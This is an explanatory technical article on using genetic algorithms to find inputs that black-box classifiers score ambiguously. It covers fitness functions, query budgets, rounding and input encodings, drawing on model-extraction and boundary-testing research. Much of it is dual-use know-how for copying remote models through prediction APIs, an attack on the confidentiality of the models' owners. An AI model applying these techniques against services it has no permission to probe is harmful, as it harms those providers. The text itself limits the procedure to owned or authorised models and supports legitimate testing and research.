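# Genetic algorithms for generating ambiguous queries to black-box classifiers

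## The task and the algorithm

A genetic algorithm is a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It holds a pool of candidate answers, ranks them, discards the worse ones, and replaces them by combining and randomly altering the rest. The method suits problems where one can measure how good a candidate is but has no formula for improving it. A machine-learning classifier running on someone else's server poses such a problem. Anyone with access can send it an input and read the answer, but the answer alone does not show how to change the input to get a different one. Given enough tries, a genetic algorithm can still find thousands of inputs that the classifier does not clearly assign to any one class.

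### Scores, black boxes and boundaries

A classifier takes an input, in practice a list of numbers such as pixel values or the fields of a loan application, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers also return a score vector, which contains a number between 0 and 1 for every class, with the numbers adding up to 1. A recogniser of handwritten digits might return 0.97 for "5", 0.02 for "6", and split the remaining 0.01 among the other eight digits. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) called these numbers confidence values, and reported that the prediction services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned them to high precision. "Confidence" is a slightly misleading word, because a classifier can return 0.97 for an image of pure static.

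Tramèr and colleagues call a model white-box if users may download it and run it locally, and black-box if users can only send it queries. Here, "remote model" means a black-box classifier whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose weights, design and training data are not. Providers typically charge by the query, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, so anyone probing such a model has a query budget, the number of inputs they may send. Authors differ in how strictly they use "black-box". Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, apply it to Mimicry, a tool that does not use the classifier's internals but relies on an image generator trained on the same data as the classifier. A genetic algorithm that starts from random numbers can work without such a generator.

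The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's top class changes. Weißl and colleagues locate it using the model's scores. Where n classes meet, each should score 1/n, so on the border between "5" and "6", those two digits should each score 1/2 and the others 0. Real scores rarely match this exactly, so an ambiguous output here means any score vector in which two or more classes share the top score or nearly do, such as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

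Inputs that the model scores ambiguously can reveal more about its decision boundary than inputs it scores decisively. For example, a classifier with a single feature, running from 0 to 100, might return class A below a hidden threshold and class B above it. If queries at 10 and 90 return A and B, the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 80, whereas the same answers at 48 and 52 would narrow that range to 4 with the same number of queries. In a real classifier the boundary is a surface in a space that may have hundreds of dimensions, but an answer from deep inside a class is still compatible with many possible boundaries. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) states that high-entropy samples, whose scores are spread evenly over the classes, characterise the boundary better. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of copying classifiers of tabular data, makes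 the more cautious claim that queries near the boundary *can* constrain a copy more than queries from a class interior.

The caution is warranted, because there are models for which the location of a query hardly matters. Take logistic regression, a simple two-class model whose score is p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), with one weight in w for each of the d features of the input x, plus a constant β. Rearranging gives log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. Every query therefore yields one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that d + 1 random queries will, with high probability, recover the model outright. No search for the boundary is necessary. (Rounding spoils this at the extremes. If a service reports five decimal places, any input with w·x + β above roughly 12.2 comes back as 1.00000 and supplies no usable equation. So even here there is some reason to avoid the most decisive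 answers.)

Tramèr and colleagues found that when they used only class labels, not scores, the benefit of boundary queries depended on the type of model. They compared uniformly random queries with two alternatives. The first searched along lines for the remote model's boundary. The second repeatedly trained a local copy and queried the points where the copy's predictions were least certain. On two-class linear models, both alternatives clearly beat random queries, and the second produced copies that agreed with the original on over 99% of tested inputs after an average of 827 queries. On linear models with more classes, the line search did no better than random queries, possibly because it had to divide its queries among several boundaries. On neural networks, neither alternative helped much with the numbers of queries tested.

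Evidence from Magara and colleagues is similarly mixed. They measured fidelity, the share of held-out inputs on which the copy and the original agree. Combining a boundary search with more varied queries raised fidelity by 5.9 percentage points on datasets with continuous features but lowered it by 1.7 points on purely categorical ones. Because they added both components at once, it is unclear how much of either change is due to the boundary search. Ambiguous inputs seem likely to help, but this depends on the model and on what the interface returns.

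### Who wants ambiguous inputs

The most studied user is someone copying a model, who sends it queries and trains a surrogate model on the answers to imitate it. Tramèr and colleagues list several motives: to avoid the charge for each query, to learn something about private training data, or to study a spam or malware filter offline and then evade it. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) classes the practice as an attack on a model's confidentiality. Copying also has legitimate uses. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* mentions compression, which aims to produce a smaller model with the same behaviour.

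A customer who relies on a remote model worries instead that the provider may have changed it without notice. A small change to the weights will probably not alter the label of an input scored 0.99 for one class, but it may well alter the label of an input balanced between two classes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses this sensitivity to detect changes in language models, where the classes are candidate next tokens. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that a checker may have to find new balanced inputs after each change, because the class boundaries may have moved.

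Finally, testers search the boundary for weak spots. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of similar inputs, one of which the system handles correctly and the other incorrectly. It is of little concern if a digit recogniser fails only on a "5" that people can't read either, but a failure on a clearly legible "5" means that the boundary passes through inputs the model should handle. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) applies boundary testing to image classifiers on three standard datasets.

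The procedure is for models that you own or have permission to test. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked commercial services, for example, they targeted models they had trained in their own accounts.

### The loop

The searcher first chooses a target score vector, which contains the scores the remote model should ideally return, such as equal scores for all classes. The searcher also sets the population size N (how many candidates to hold at one time), the number of generations G (how many rounds of scoring and replacement to run), the number of parents k to keep in each round, and the range of values allowed for each input feature.

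```
population ← N random inputs within the value ranges
archive    ← empty

repeat for G generations:
    send every input in population to the remote model    # N queries
    store every input with its score vector in archive
    fitness of an input ← −cross-entropy(target, its score vector)
    stop early if the population has ceased to improve
    parents ← the k inputs with the highest fitness
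    population ← empty
    until population holds N inputs:
        draw two parents and combine them into a child    # crossover
        change the child at random                        # mutation
        move any feature outside its value range back in
        add the child to population

return archive
```

The algorithm ranks candidates by fitness, which is the negative of cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is minus the sum over classes of the target score times the logarithm of the returned score. It falls as the returned scores approach the target, so negating it gives better candidates higher fitness. The ratio k/N is the selection rate. The algorithm doesn't require access to the model's internals, because selection uses only the returned scores, and crossover and mutation operate only on the inputs.

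No published system appears to run exactly this loop, but each of its main parts has precedents. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) uses a genetic algorithm with a black-box classifier in its fitness function to explain a single decision. The algorithm starts from N copies of the input and runs twice, once to collect neighbours that the classifier puts in the same class and once to collect neighbours that it puts in another. The resulting points are denser near the decision boundary than uniformly random ones. Magara and colleagues also generate queries by crossover and mutation, but to cover the input space more widely. They find the boundary in a separate step that takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the segment between them.

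The closest relative is BAM (Boundary Aware Model-extraction), which Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024) presented in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*. BAM starts by querying N random inputs, keeps the k fittest as parents, and makes the next N by adding scaled random noise to those parents. It repeats this process, then trains a surrogate on everything it has collected. Unlike the loop above, BAM has no crossover and no target score vector. Biton Dor and Mirsky omit crossover because they want to explore the model spatially, but none of their experiments tests a version that includes it. In place of a target, BAM ranks inputs by their top score alone and treats the lowest as the fittest. Biton Dor and Mirsky set N to 20,000 and k to 6,000 for Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and halved both numbers for larger photographs of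 monkeys, which kept the selection rate at 30%.

### Why the whole set is the product

The result of this algorithm is its archive, which holds every input it has queried and the classifier's answers. In ordinary optimisation, the goal is the best individual in the final population, such as a single antenna design. Biton Dor and Mirsky explicitly regard an individual as a sample to label and add to the training data, not as a solution. If selection rejects an input as a parent, the input and its answer remain in the archive. The random first generation also stays, although most of its members receive a high score for some class and are therefore not ambiguous.

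An optimiser could succeed by converging on one highly ambiguous input, but that result would be close to worthless for copying a classifier, since 20,000 near-identical inputs carry hardly more information than one. The usefulness of the queries depends on the whole set, yet the basic loop scores each candidate separately and does not reward variety. In preliminary experiments, Riccio and Tonella found that without a diversity term in the fitness function, their search tended to get stuck and covered only a tiny portion of the boundary. They rewarded distance from solutions already found, and made their final output an archive of varied boundary pairs.

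How much of the archive to keep depends on its purpose. Someone copying the classifier can train on all of it. Someone checking the classifier for changes needs only the inputs with the closest ties, and perhaps few of those. A tester would want inputs spread along the boundary and would discard static that no real user could submit.

### What a run costs

Each generation sends its whole population to the remote model, so

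queries = population size × number of generations.

A search with 20,000 candidates and 30 generations requires 600,000 queries. The selection rate does not affect this total, and neither do crossover and mutation, which run on the searcher's own computer.

BAM's published totals are slightly higher than the formula predicts. Biton Dor and Mirsky report 0.62 million queries for Fashion-MNIST, 0.82 million for CIFAR-10 and 1.41 million for the monkeys, where 30, 40 and 140 generations would give 0.60, 0.80 and 1.40 million. The excess is exactly one population in each case, which would fit a final batch of children that the attack also queried. (One passage of the paper gives the generation counts for the first two datasets the other way round, but the totals settle which is which.)

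The time and money needed for 600,000 queries depend on where the victim model runs. Biton Dor and Mirsky ran it on their own hardware and finished querying for Fashion-MNIST in two minutes, while training the surrogate took two hours. On a commercial interface, at the prices Tramèr and colleagues recorded in 2016, the same number of queries would have cost $60 on Amazon and at least $300 on Google. They also measured delays of about a tenth of a second per query on Amazon and half a second on BigML. Sent one at a time, the queries would take nearly 17 hours on Amazon and about three and a half days on BigML. Sending the queries within a generation in parallel shortens the wait, but the generations must run in sequence because the algorithm needs the scores from one to choose parents for the next.

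With a smaller query budget, a genetic algorithm has to trade population size against the number of generations. Magara and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries for most of their datasets and 100 for the smallest. Spreading 1,000 queries over 30 generations would leave about 33 candidates in each, which is few for a search meant to trace an entire boundary. On handwritten digits, Riccio and Tonella used populations of 100 for 4,000 generations, or about 400,000 mutated candidates. On a self-driving car, where each evaluation required a simulated drive, they used populations of only 12 for 100 generations.

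## Scoring candidates against a target score vector

The remote model's answers affect the search only through the fitness calculation. If that calculation ranks the wrong candidates first, a larger population and more generations only help the search find the wrong inputs. Cross-entropy is a natural choice of fitness, but with the most obvious target, equal scores for every class, it can rank a confident answer above an almost perfect tie.

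### Cross-entropy and its minimum

Let t be the target score vector, p the score vector that the remote model returns, and C the number of classes. The cross-entropy is

H(t, p) = −(t₁ ln p₁ + t₂ ln p₂ + … + t_C ln p_C),

where ln is the natural logarithm and any class with a target score of 0 drops out. Suppose the target gives three classes 1/3 each and the model returns (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Then H = −(ln 0.4 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.2)/3, which is about 1.15.

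Whether 1.15 is good depends on the lowest value available, which is not zero. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H(t, p) = H(t) + KL(t‖p), with H(t) = −Σ tᵢ ln tᵢ and KL(t‖p) = Σ tᵢ ln(tᵢ/pᵢ).

H(t) is the target's own entropy, a measure of how evenly its scores spread over the classes, and it does not depend on the model's answer. KL(t‖p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the excess over that entropy. It cannot be negative. For every positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, so putting x = pᵢ/tᵢ gives

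−KL(t‖p) = Σ tᵢ ln(pᵢ/tᵢ) ≤ Σ (pᵢ − tᵢ) ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the classes with a positive target score. The excess disappears only when every pᵢ equals tᵢ. Cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the model returns exactly the target, and its value there is H(t).

The minimum cross-entropy for a uniform target over C classes is ln C, or 1.10 for three classes and 2.30 for ten. With a uniform three-class target, the answer (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores only 0.05 above the minimum. For a tie between two classes, the minimum is ln 2, or 0.69, however many other classes the model has. A ten-class run with a uniform target is nearly finished when its cross-entropy reaches 2.31, even though that value looks poor.

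A loop that keeps the k best candidates uses only their order. If all candidates share one target, subtracting H(t) or taking logarithms to base 2 changes every fitness value but not the ranking. If some candidates have a ten-way tie as their target and others a two-way tie, the searcher should compare fitness values after subtracting each target's H(t). Some genetic algorithms also depend on the size of the differences. *GenAttack* (2018), which alters an image until a classifier returns a chosen wrong label, converts fitness into selection probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total, so the base of the logarithm would matter there. GenAttack's fitness also rises with the score of one class and falls with the scores of the others. This rewards candidates for moving past the decision boundary, whereas a search for ambiguous inputs should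 stop at it.

The arguments of the cross-entropy are easy to swap by mistake. With a uniform target, swapping them gives H(p, t) = −Σ pᵢ ln(1/C) = ln C, because the returned scores add up to 1. Every candidate then has the same fitness, so selection is no better than drawing parents at random. In a ten-class run, the mistake shows up as a cross-entropy of 2.303 for every input in every generation.

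With a two-class target the same mistake is harder to spot. The target contains zeros, so the code has to replace them with a tiny number before taking logarithms. The swapped formula then penalises only the scores outside the two chosen classes, and a fully confident prediction of either class does as well as a tie between them. The logarithm should be applied to the model's scores, not the target's, whichever order the notation lists them in. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024), for example, writes H(P, Q) = −Σ Qᵢ log Pᵢ, with the logarithm on the first argument.

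### Four fitness functions on the same answers

The searcher can score candidates by cross-entropy to a uniform target, cross-entropy to a two-class target, the entropy of the returned scores, H(p), or BAM's fitness, which is the negative of the highest score. The last two need no target. If the model has only two classes and the target scores are equal, all four measures rank candidates identically, because they depend only on how far the top score is from 1/2. With three or more classes, their rankings can differ greatly.

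| Returned scores | Cross-entropy to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Cross-entropy to (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Entropy | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 2.03 | 1.55 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 1.24 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.45 |
| (0.5, 0.4999, 0.0001) | 3.53 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.33 |

Higher is fitter in the entropy column, and lower is fitter in the others.

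Under the uniform target, the near-perfect tie ranks last, behind an answer that gives one class 90%. The tie's cross-entropy is (0.69 + 0.69 + 9.21)/3, and most of it comes from the third class, whose score of 0.0001 has a logarithm of −9.21. Uniform cross-entropy ranks answers by the geometric mean of their scores, which a single tiny score lowers sharply. With three classes, each tenfold fall in one class's score adds 0.77 to the cross-entropy. A two-way tie falls behind (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) once the third class has less than about 0.9%.

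This is probably not rare. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* describes modern neural networks as over-confident, with nearly all the weight on the predicted class. For an input between "4" and "9", such a model may well give the other eight digits far less than 0.9% each, and a uniform target would steer the search away from that input.

The same sensitivity is an advantage early in a run, when most candidates receive confident answers. If the runner-up score rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001, the highest score falls only from 0.999999 to 0.9999, but the natural logarithm of the runner-up score rises by 4.6. Cross-entropy therefore produces a much larger difference in fitness between such candidates, which helps if selection uses the size of fitness values. If selection uses only ranks, the larger difference is still less likely to be lost to numerical error.

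A two-class target avoids the problem, because the sum has no logarithm terms for classes outside the chosen pair. It also lets the searcher choose the pair, which neither entropy nor the highest score allows. But the score does not measure balance alone. An answer of (0.55, 0.45, 0) scores 0.698, while the exact tie (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) scores 0.713 and ranks worse. Near the optimum, a gap of ten percentage points between the two classes raises the score about as much as giving half a percentage point to a third class. A searcher who cares mainly about balance should re-sort the results by the gap.

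Entropy and the highest score both rank the near-tie above the 90% answer, but they also rank (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) above the near-tie, even though one class there leads by 17.5 points. Both measures give their best value when all classes score equally, so a candidate that has reached a two-way tie can still improve its rank by moving away from it.

Biton Dor and Mirsky observed this movement in BAM and consider it useful. When the classifier is confident about a parent, some of the parent's children have a slightly lower top score, and selection keeps those until two classes are tied. After that, a mutation that favours either class raises the top score again, so the surviving candidates follow the boundary between the two until a third class ties with them. The drift continues towards ties among more classes until the scores reach an equilibrium or mutation can no longer find an improvement.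 This gives someone mapping boundaries a useful archive of inputs, but it is less useful to someone who wanted the final generation to lie between two particular classes.

The most direct measure of a tie is the gap between the two highest scores, or between their logarithms if the second-highest score may be tiny. The gap is zero exactly when the top two scores are equal, regardless of the other scores, so this measure would rank the three-way tie and the near-tie first in the table. No published study appears to compare these measures directly as fitness functions for a genetic algorithm. Based on the arithmetic alone, cross-entropy seems safer with a two-class target when the model has many classes, and a uniform target seems reasonable only if the model is known to spread its scores across classes.

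### Which ties exist

A target is useful only if some input can bring the model near it. An n-way tie imposes n − 1 equalities, since each class's score must match the next one's, and each equality normally removes one dimension from the set of inputs that qualify. A Fashion-MNIST image has 784 pixels, so two-way ties would typically form a surface of 783 dimensions, and ten-way ties, if there are any, a set of 775. Even 775 dimensions leave plenty of freedom, but a blind search is much less likely to find a ten-way tie than a two-way one. Suppose that a random input had a 1% chance of roughly satisfying each equality, and that the chances were independent. A two-way tie would then turn up once in a hundred tries and a ten-way tie once in 10¹⁸.

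A model may have too few features for some ties to be possible. A ten-way tie requires nine equalities, which five continuous features cannot in general satisfy. Even some two-way ties may be impossible. For example, if a model with one feature x, running from 0 to 100, returns class A below 30, class B from 30 to 70 and class C above 70, then A and C never share the top score, because B's range lies between theirs.

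If no input produces the target tie, the search can converge on an input that the classifier labels with high confidence. In this example, let the scores of A, B and C be proportional to e^(0.2(30−x)), 1 and e^(0.2(x−70)). With a target of 1/2 each for A and C, cross-entropy is lowest at x = 50, so the search would converge on the middle of class B, where A and C score 1.8% each and B scores 96%. A uniform target leads to the same point, because its cross-entropy is 2.70 at x = 50 but 3.36 at x = 30, where A and B tie. Maximizing entropy or minimizing the highest score would lead to the actual boundaries at 30 and 70.

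A classifier can also have a boundary where no input produces tied scores. A decision tree, for example, uses yes-or-no questions to sort inputs into groups and returns fixed scores for each group. If neighbouring groups score (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the top class changes between them, but no input scores close to (0.5, 0.5). Fitness is then constant on each side, so the scores don't indicate where the boundary lies.

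Ties are easier to reach in large neural networks, at least with access to their internals. Bai and colleagues start from ordinary photographs and use the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects each score, to push the images towards ties among chosen classes. They aim for ties of up to 10 classes on CIFAR-10 and up to 500 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their objective is entropy summed over the chosen classes only. (For a pair, that sum peaks when both scores are 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than 1/2, provided other classes can take the remainder.) Their results suggest that small changes to real images can produce approximate ties among many classes, but don't show how often a genetic algorithm would find such ties without gradients.

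Ambiguous queries are also easier to find for some pairs of classes than for others. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) tested image classifiers with a tool called *SINVAD*. Starting from real images of one digit, its genetic algorithm searched for a similar image that the classifier would label as a specified other digit. The search often failed. It succeeded more often for pairs that the classifier tended to confuse, and when the researchers deliberately mixed up the training labels of "0" and "1", the success rate rose with the amount of mixing. The algorithm may miss a boundary that exists, so a failed search does not prove that there is none. But a searcher should expect some two-class targets to use up their share of the budget and produce nothing.

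Ten classes give 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. Dividing 600,000 queries equally among them leaves about 13,300 for each, or 30 generations of 444 candidates. The 1,000 classes common in ImageNet classifiers give 499,500 pairs, which leaves about one query for each, too few for separate runs. A single run can instead give each candidate its own target, a tie between its two highest-scoring classes. The cross-entropy then becomes −½ ln(p₍₁₎p₍₂₎), where p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the top two scores, and the run can approach a tie between any pair. Bai and colleagues do something comparable by default, choosing the classes that already score highest for the starting image. The drawback is less control over which pairs the run covers, because the population is likely to gather at the boundaries that are easiest to reach.

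### Rounded scores, temperature and bare labels

The formulas so far assume exact scores, but real interfaces round them, sometimes on purpose as a defence. If a service reports two decimal places, a score of 0.004 comes back as 0.00, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Under a uniform target, every candidate whose returned scores include a zero then has infinite cross-entropy, so the algorithm can't rank those candidates against each other.

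The usual repair is to set a floor, replacing any score below some small number with that number before taking logarithms. Under a uniform target, the floor can change which candidate ranks higher, though programmers often pick something like 10⁻¹² and don't revisit it. For example, the candidate (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) scores 2.03, where lower is better. The rounded tie (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) scores 9.67 with a floor of 10⁻¹², which is far worse, and 2.23 with a floor of 0.005, which is slightly worse. With a floor of 0.01 it scores 2.00 and ranks higher. Half the last reported digit, 0.005 in this case, is a defensible floor because a reported 0.00 means that the true score lies between 0 and 0.005. For a two-class target, the floor matters only when the classifier reports zero for one of the two chosen classes.

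A floor cannot restore differences lost to rounding. If a model returns (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) for two inputs, all four functions give them equal fitness, although their true runner-up scores may differ a thousandfold. A random first generation may consist largely of such inputs, leaving the search little to select on until a mutation produces a runner-up score that rounds above zero. The effect is milder late in a run, when scores of 0.504 and 0.496 both appear as 0.50, so near-ties look exact and selection stops improving them.

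Temperature scaling changes how sharply scores differ. A neural network first computes one unrestricted number per class, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into scores. Dividing every logit by a temperature τ beforehand flattens the scores if τ is above 1 and sharpens them if it is below 1. The searcher never sees the logits, but *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* proves that this is no obstacle. The logarithm of a returned score equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, and softmax ignores such a constant. One can therefore raise each returned score to the power 1/τ and divide by the new total:

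qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ pⱼ^(1/τ).

The paper uses high temperatures, of 100 and 1,000, to train surrogates. The same identity applies to fitness and requires no queries. Changing the temperature keeps equal scores equal and preserves the order of the classes within an answer, but it can change the order of the candidates. At τ = 1/2, which means squaring the scores and renormalising, (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) becomes (0.82, 0.09, 0.09), and its entropy drops from 0.95 to 0.60. The near-tie (0.5, 0.4999, 0.0001) keeps an entropy of 0.69 and now ranks higher, as it should. Sharpening therefore makes entropy a better detector of two-way ties. With the uniform target, however, the 90% answer still outranks the near-tie at both τ = 1/2 and τ = 10. Temperature does not affect a ranking based on the difference between the logarithms of the top two scores, because it multiplies that difference by the same factor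 for every candidate.

Some services return only the winning label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020), which uses a genetic algorithm to mislead text classifiers, points out that optimisation guided by probability scores fails in this setting. Giving the returned label a score of 1 and the others 0 does not help, because once the zeros are replaced with a small floor value, every answer has the same cross-entropy to a uniform target and the fitness function cannot rank the candidates.

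A label shows whether a candidate is across a boundary from a given input, and distance can rank the candidates that are. Kang and colleagues start from one real image and give a candidate infinitely bad fitness if it has the same label as that image. If the label differs, fitness is the distance between the two images, and smaller is better. The best candidate is therefore the nearest input with another label, which has to lie right at the boundary. They measure distance between compressed versions of the images, produced by an autoencoder, a network trained to shrink an image to a short list of numbers and rebuild it. One of their results could pass for either a "4" or a "9".

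To check that such images were near the classifier's boundary, they switched off random neurons and recorded how much the scores varied. On handwritten digits, the variation was 0.75 for generated images and 0.14 for ordinary test images. This evidence is indirect, but the difference is large. The rule has two weaknesses for a black-box search. First, the autoencoder needs training images similar to the classifier's own, although one could measure distance on the raw features instead. Second, if no candidate in the first generation has crossed a boundary, all candidates have infinitely bad fitness, so selection can't distinguish between them.

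Alternatively, the searcher can take scores from a surrogate model. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023), a method for copying models through label-only interfaces, first selects queries by the entropy of its extracted model's predictions. It then narrows them to a varied subset, and finally to the inputs on which the extracted and remote models disagree most. A genetic algorithm could likewise compute cross-entropy on a surrogate's scores and send only the best candidates to the remote model. Computing fitness would then require no queries to the remote model, but an inaccurate surrogate would lead the search to the surrogate's decision boundaries, which may be far from the remote model's.

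### Low confidence and distance to the boundary

All the score-based functions measure how close the returned scores are to a tie, not how far the input would have to move to change its label. A near-tie doesn't guarantee that this distance is small, even in a model as simple as logistic regression. There, the distance from an input with score p to the boundary is the absolute value of log(p/(1 − p)) divided by the length of the weight vector w. That length is the model's steepness, the rate at which the log-odds change as the input moves straight towards the boundary. An input scored 0.6 is 4.1 units from the boundary in a model with a steepness of 0.1, while an input scored 0.9 is only 0.22 units away in a model with a steepness of 10.

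Within one logistic regression, the steepness is constant, so a lower top score means a shorter distance to the decision boundary. This isn't guaranteed in neural networks, because their boundaries are steeper in some places than in others. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) places test inputs near steep stretches of the boundary, where the outputs are highly sensitive to tampering with the model.

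A search guided by scores will tend to find many ambiguous candidates where scores change gradually across the boundary and few where they change steeply, even if the steep stretches are just as important to the model's behaviour. Around a straight boundary, the strip in which both classes score between 0.4 and 0.6 has a width of 0.81 divided by the steepness. Where the boundary is ten times steeper, the strip is ten times narrower, and a random mutation is correspondingly less likely to land in it.

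If distance to the boundary matters, the searcher has to measure it in input space. The searcher can pair an ambiguous candidate with a nearby archived input that has a different label, then run the halving search of Magara and colleagues between them. Ten more queries locate a boundary crossing to within a thousandth of the original separation. The distance from the candidate to that crossing is an upper limit on its distance to the boundary, since another direction may have a closer crossing.

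## Encoding inputs, setting value ranges and starting the population

A fitness function can rank only the inputs that the search produces. If a run on Fashion-MNIST starts from 20,000 images of random noise, the first generation may contain no images that the classifier labels as sneakers. The search can then reach the sneaker boundaries only by mutating images from other classes. Choices made before the first round of selection therefore partly determine how much of the boundary a run covers.

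### Encodings

The encoding is the list of numbers that crossover and mutation act on. It can be the input itself, a set of small changes to a real input, or a latent vector that a generative model turns into an image. The table compares these options for a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels. Its latent vector sizes come from *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), which tested three kinds of generative model on handwritten digits.

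| Encoding | Numbers to search | Data needed beforehand | Look of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 784 | None | Usually static |
| Bounded change to a seed | 784, each in a narrow range | At least one real input | Close to the seed if the bound is small |
| Latent vector | 100 to 16,384 | A trained generator | Often natural, but not reliably |

BAM encodes images as raw pixels, which takes 150,528 numbers for each monkey photograph. A raw encoding can represent every input that the model accepts. Most of these inputs look like random noise, but that may not matter to someone copying a model. Tabular data needs far fewer numbers, but the search can still produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment.

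With a bounded change, the searcher sends the seed plus a list of changes, none larger than a chosen limit. Biton Dor and Mirsky allowed changes of 30/255 of the pixel range when they used copied models to create misleading images. Under that limit, each pixel can cover at most 24% of its range, so changes to one 784-pixel seed can reach less than one part in 10⁴⁹² of all possible images. Maryam and colleagues also object that methods that alter existing images leave much of the input space untested. Using many seeds covers more of that space, but only the regions around those seeds.

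A latent encoding restricts the search to images that a generator can produce. *Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) uses a population of 30 latent vectors, with entries initialized at random between −3 and 3. The generator turns each vector into an image, the remote model scores the image, and the search keeps the 10 best vectors and adds mutated copies. Fitness is the squared difference between the returned scores and a target that gives one class a score of 1, so the search favors images that the model assigns to that class with high confidence. A target with equal scores for two or more classes would make it favor ambiguous images instead.

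The generator can be trained without the remote model's training data. Bărbălău and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 photographs to copy a clothing classifier, and used generators of celebrity faces or of cats and dogs to copy the monkey classifier. The resulting images may not look like anything recognizable, however. One search began with an image of a dog and ended with one that the classifier scored 99.98% for a bald uakari, a red-faced monkey, although the researchers concede that it does not really resemble a monkey.

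Even generators trained on the classifier's own data can produce unnatural images. Maryam and colleagues used such generators to search for misclassified images and showed each result to two people. The share that both accepted as belonging to the task ranged from 23% for a diffusion model on house numbers to 100% for the same kind of model on pizzas. A latent vector can also be longer than the image. Their diffusion model needed 16,384 numbers to draw a 784-pixel digit, while a variational autoencoder, a simpler generator, needed 400. The diffusion model took 0.96 seconds per digit and the autoencoder 0.27 milliseconds. Generating 600,000 candidates one at a time would therefore take nearly a week with the diffusion model and less than three minutes with the autoencoder.

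Text prompts are a more recent option. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evolves them indirectly. Each of the genetic algorithm's 10 candidates is a set of up to three images: a real example of the intended class, a synthetic image that the remote model put in that class, and a synthetic image that it put in another. A separate optimiser finds a prompt that matches the first two and avoids the features of the third, and an image generator draws 10 pictures from it. Fitness is the share of those pictures that the remote model assigns to the intended class. The method needs only one real image per class and no scores, but every evaluation takes 10 queries. It also doesn't transfer directly to ambiguous inputs, because a prompt whose pictures split evenly between two classes might produce five obvious cats and five obvious dogs, with none near the boundary.

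### Value ranges

Each number in the encoding needs a minimum and a maximum value. Image files store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Many models take these values divided by 255, which gives a range of 0 to 1. Others also standardise the result by subtracting the mean of the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, a pixel stored as 204 becomes 0.8 and then 1.2, and the range becomes −2 to 2. Tabular data need a separate range for each numeric column, such as 18 to 100 for age, and a list of permitted values for each categorical feature.

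Confusing these conventions can ruin a run without producing an error message. If the service divides by 255 but the candidates already range from 0 to 1, the model receives values between 0 and 0.004. Every candidate is then almost black, and the scores hardly differ.

The opposite mistake is to send values up to 255 to a model that expects at most 1. Many neural networks consist mainly of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Far outside the training range, the logits of such a network grow roughly in proportion to the size of the input. Suppose one logit of a two-class model exceeds the other by 2 on an ordinary input, which gives scores of 0.88 and 0.12. If the input values are 255 times too large, the difference grows to about 510, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the lower score to zero. Nearly every candidate then receives a score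 of exactly 1 for some class, so fitness no longer distinguishes between them. In networks with sigmoid or tanh units, whose outputs level off, the scores may stop changing with the input.

Mutation will push some values past the limits even when the range is right. Clipping moves such a value to the nearest limit, so 1.07 becomes 1. This makes values pile up at the edges. For example, if mutation adds uniform noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, a pixel at 0.95 has a one-in-four chance of ending at exactly 1. Reflection, which turns 1.07 into 0.93, avoids the pile-up. To prevent unrealistic images, Maryam and colleagues clip latent vectors to the limits observed while training the generator.

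Services that take ordinary image files also require whole-number pixel values. On the 0-to-1 scale, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart, so a child whose pixels all differ from its parent's by much less than that may round back to the parent and waste a query. Rounding can also move a tied score away from 0.5. In a logistic regression on 784 pixels with every weight equal to 1 or −1, it would typically shift the log-odds by about 0.03, enough to change a score of 0.500 to 0.508. If every rounding error shifted the score in the same direction, it would become 0.82.

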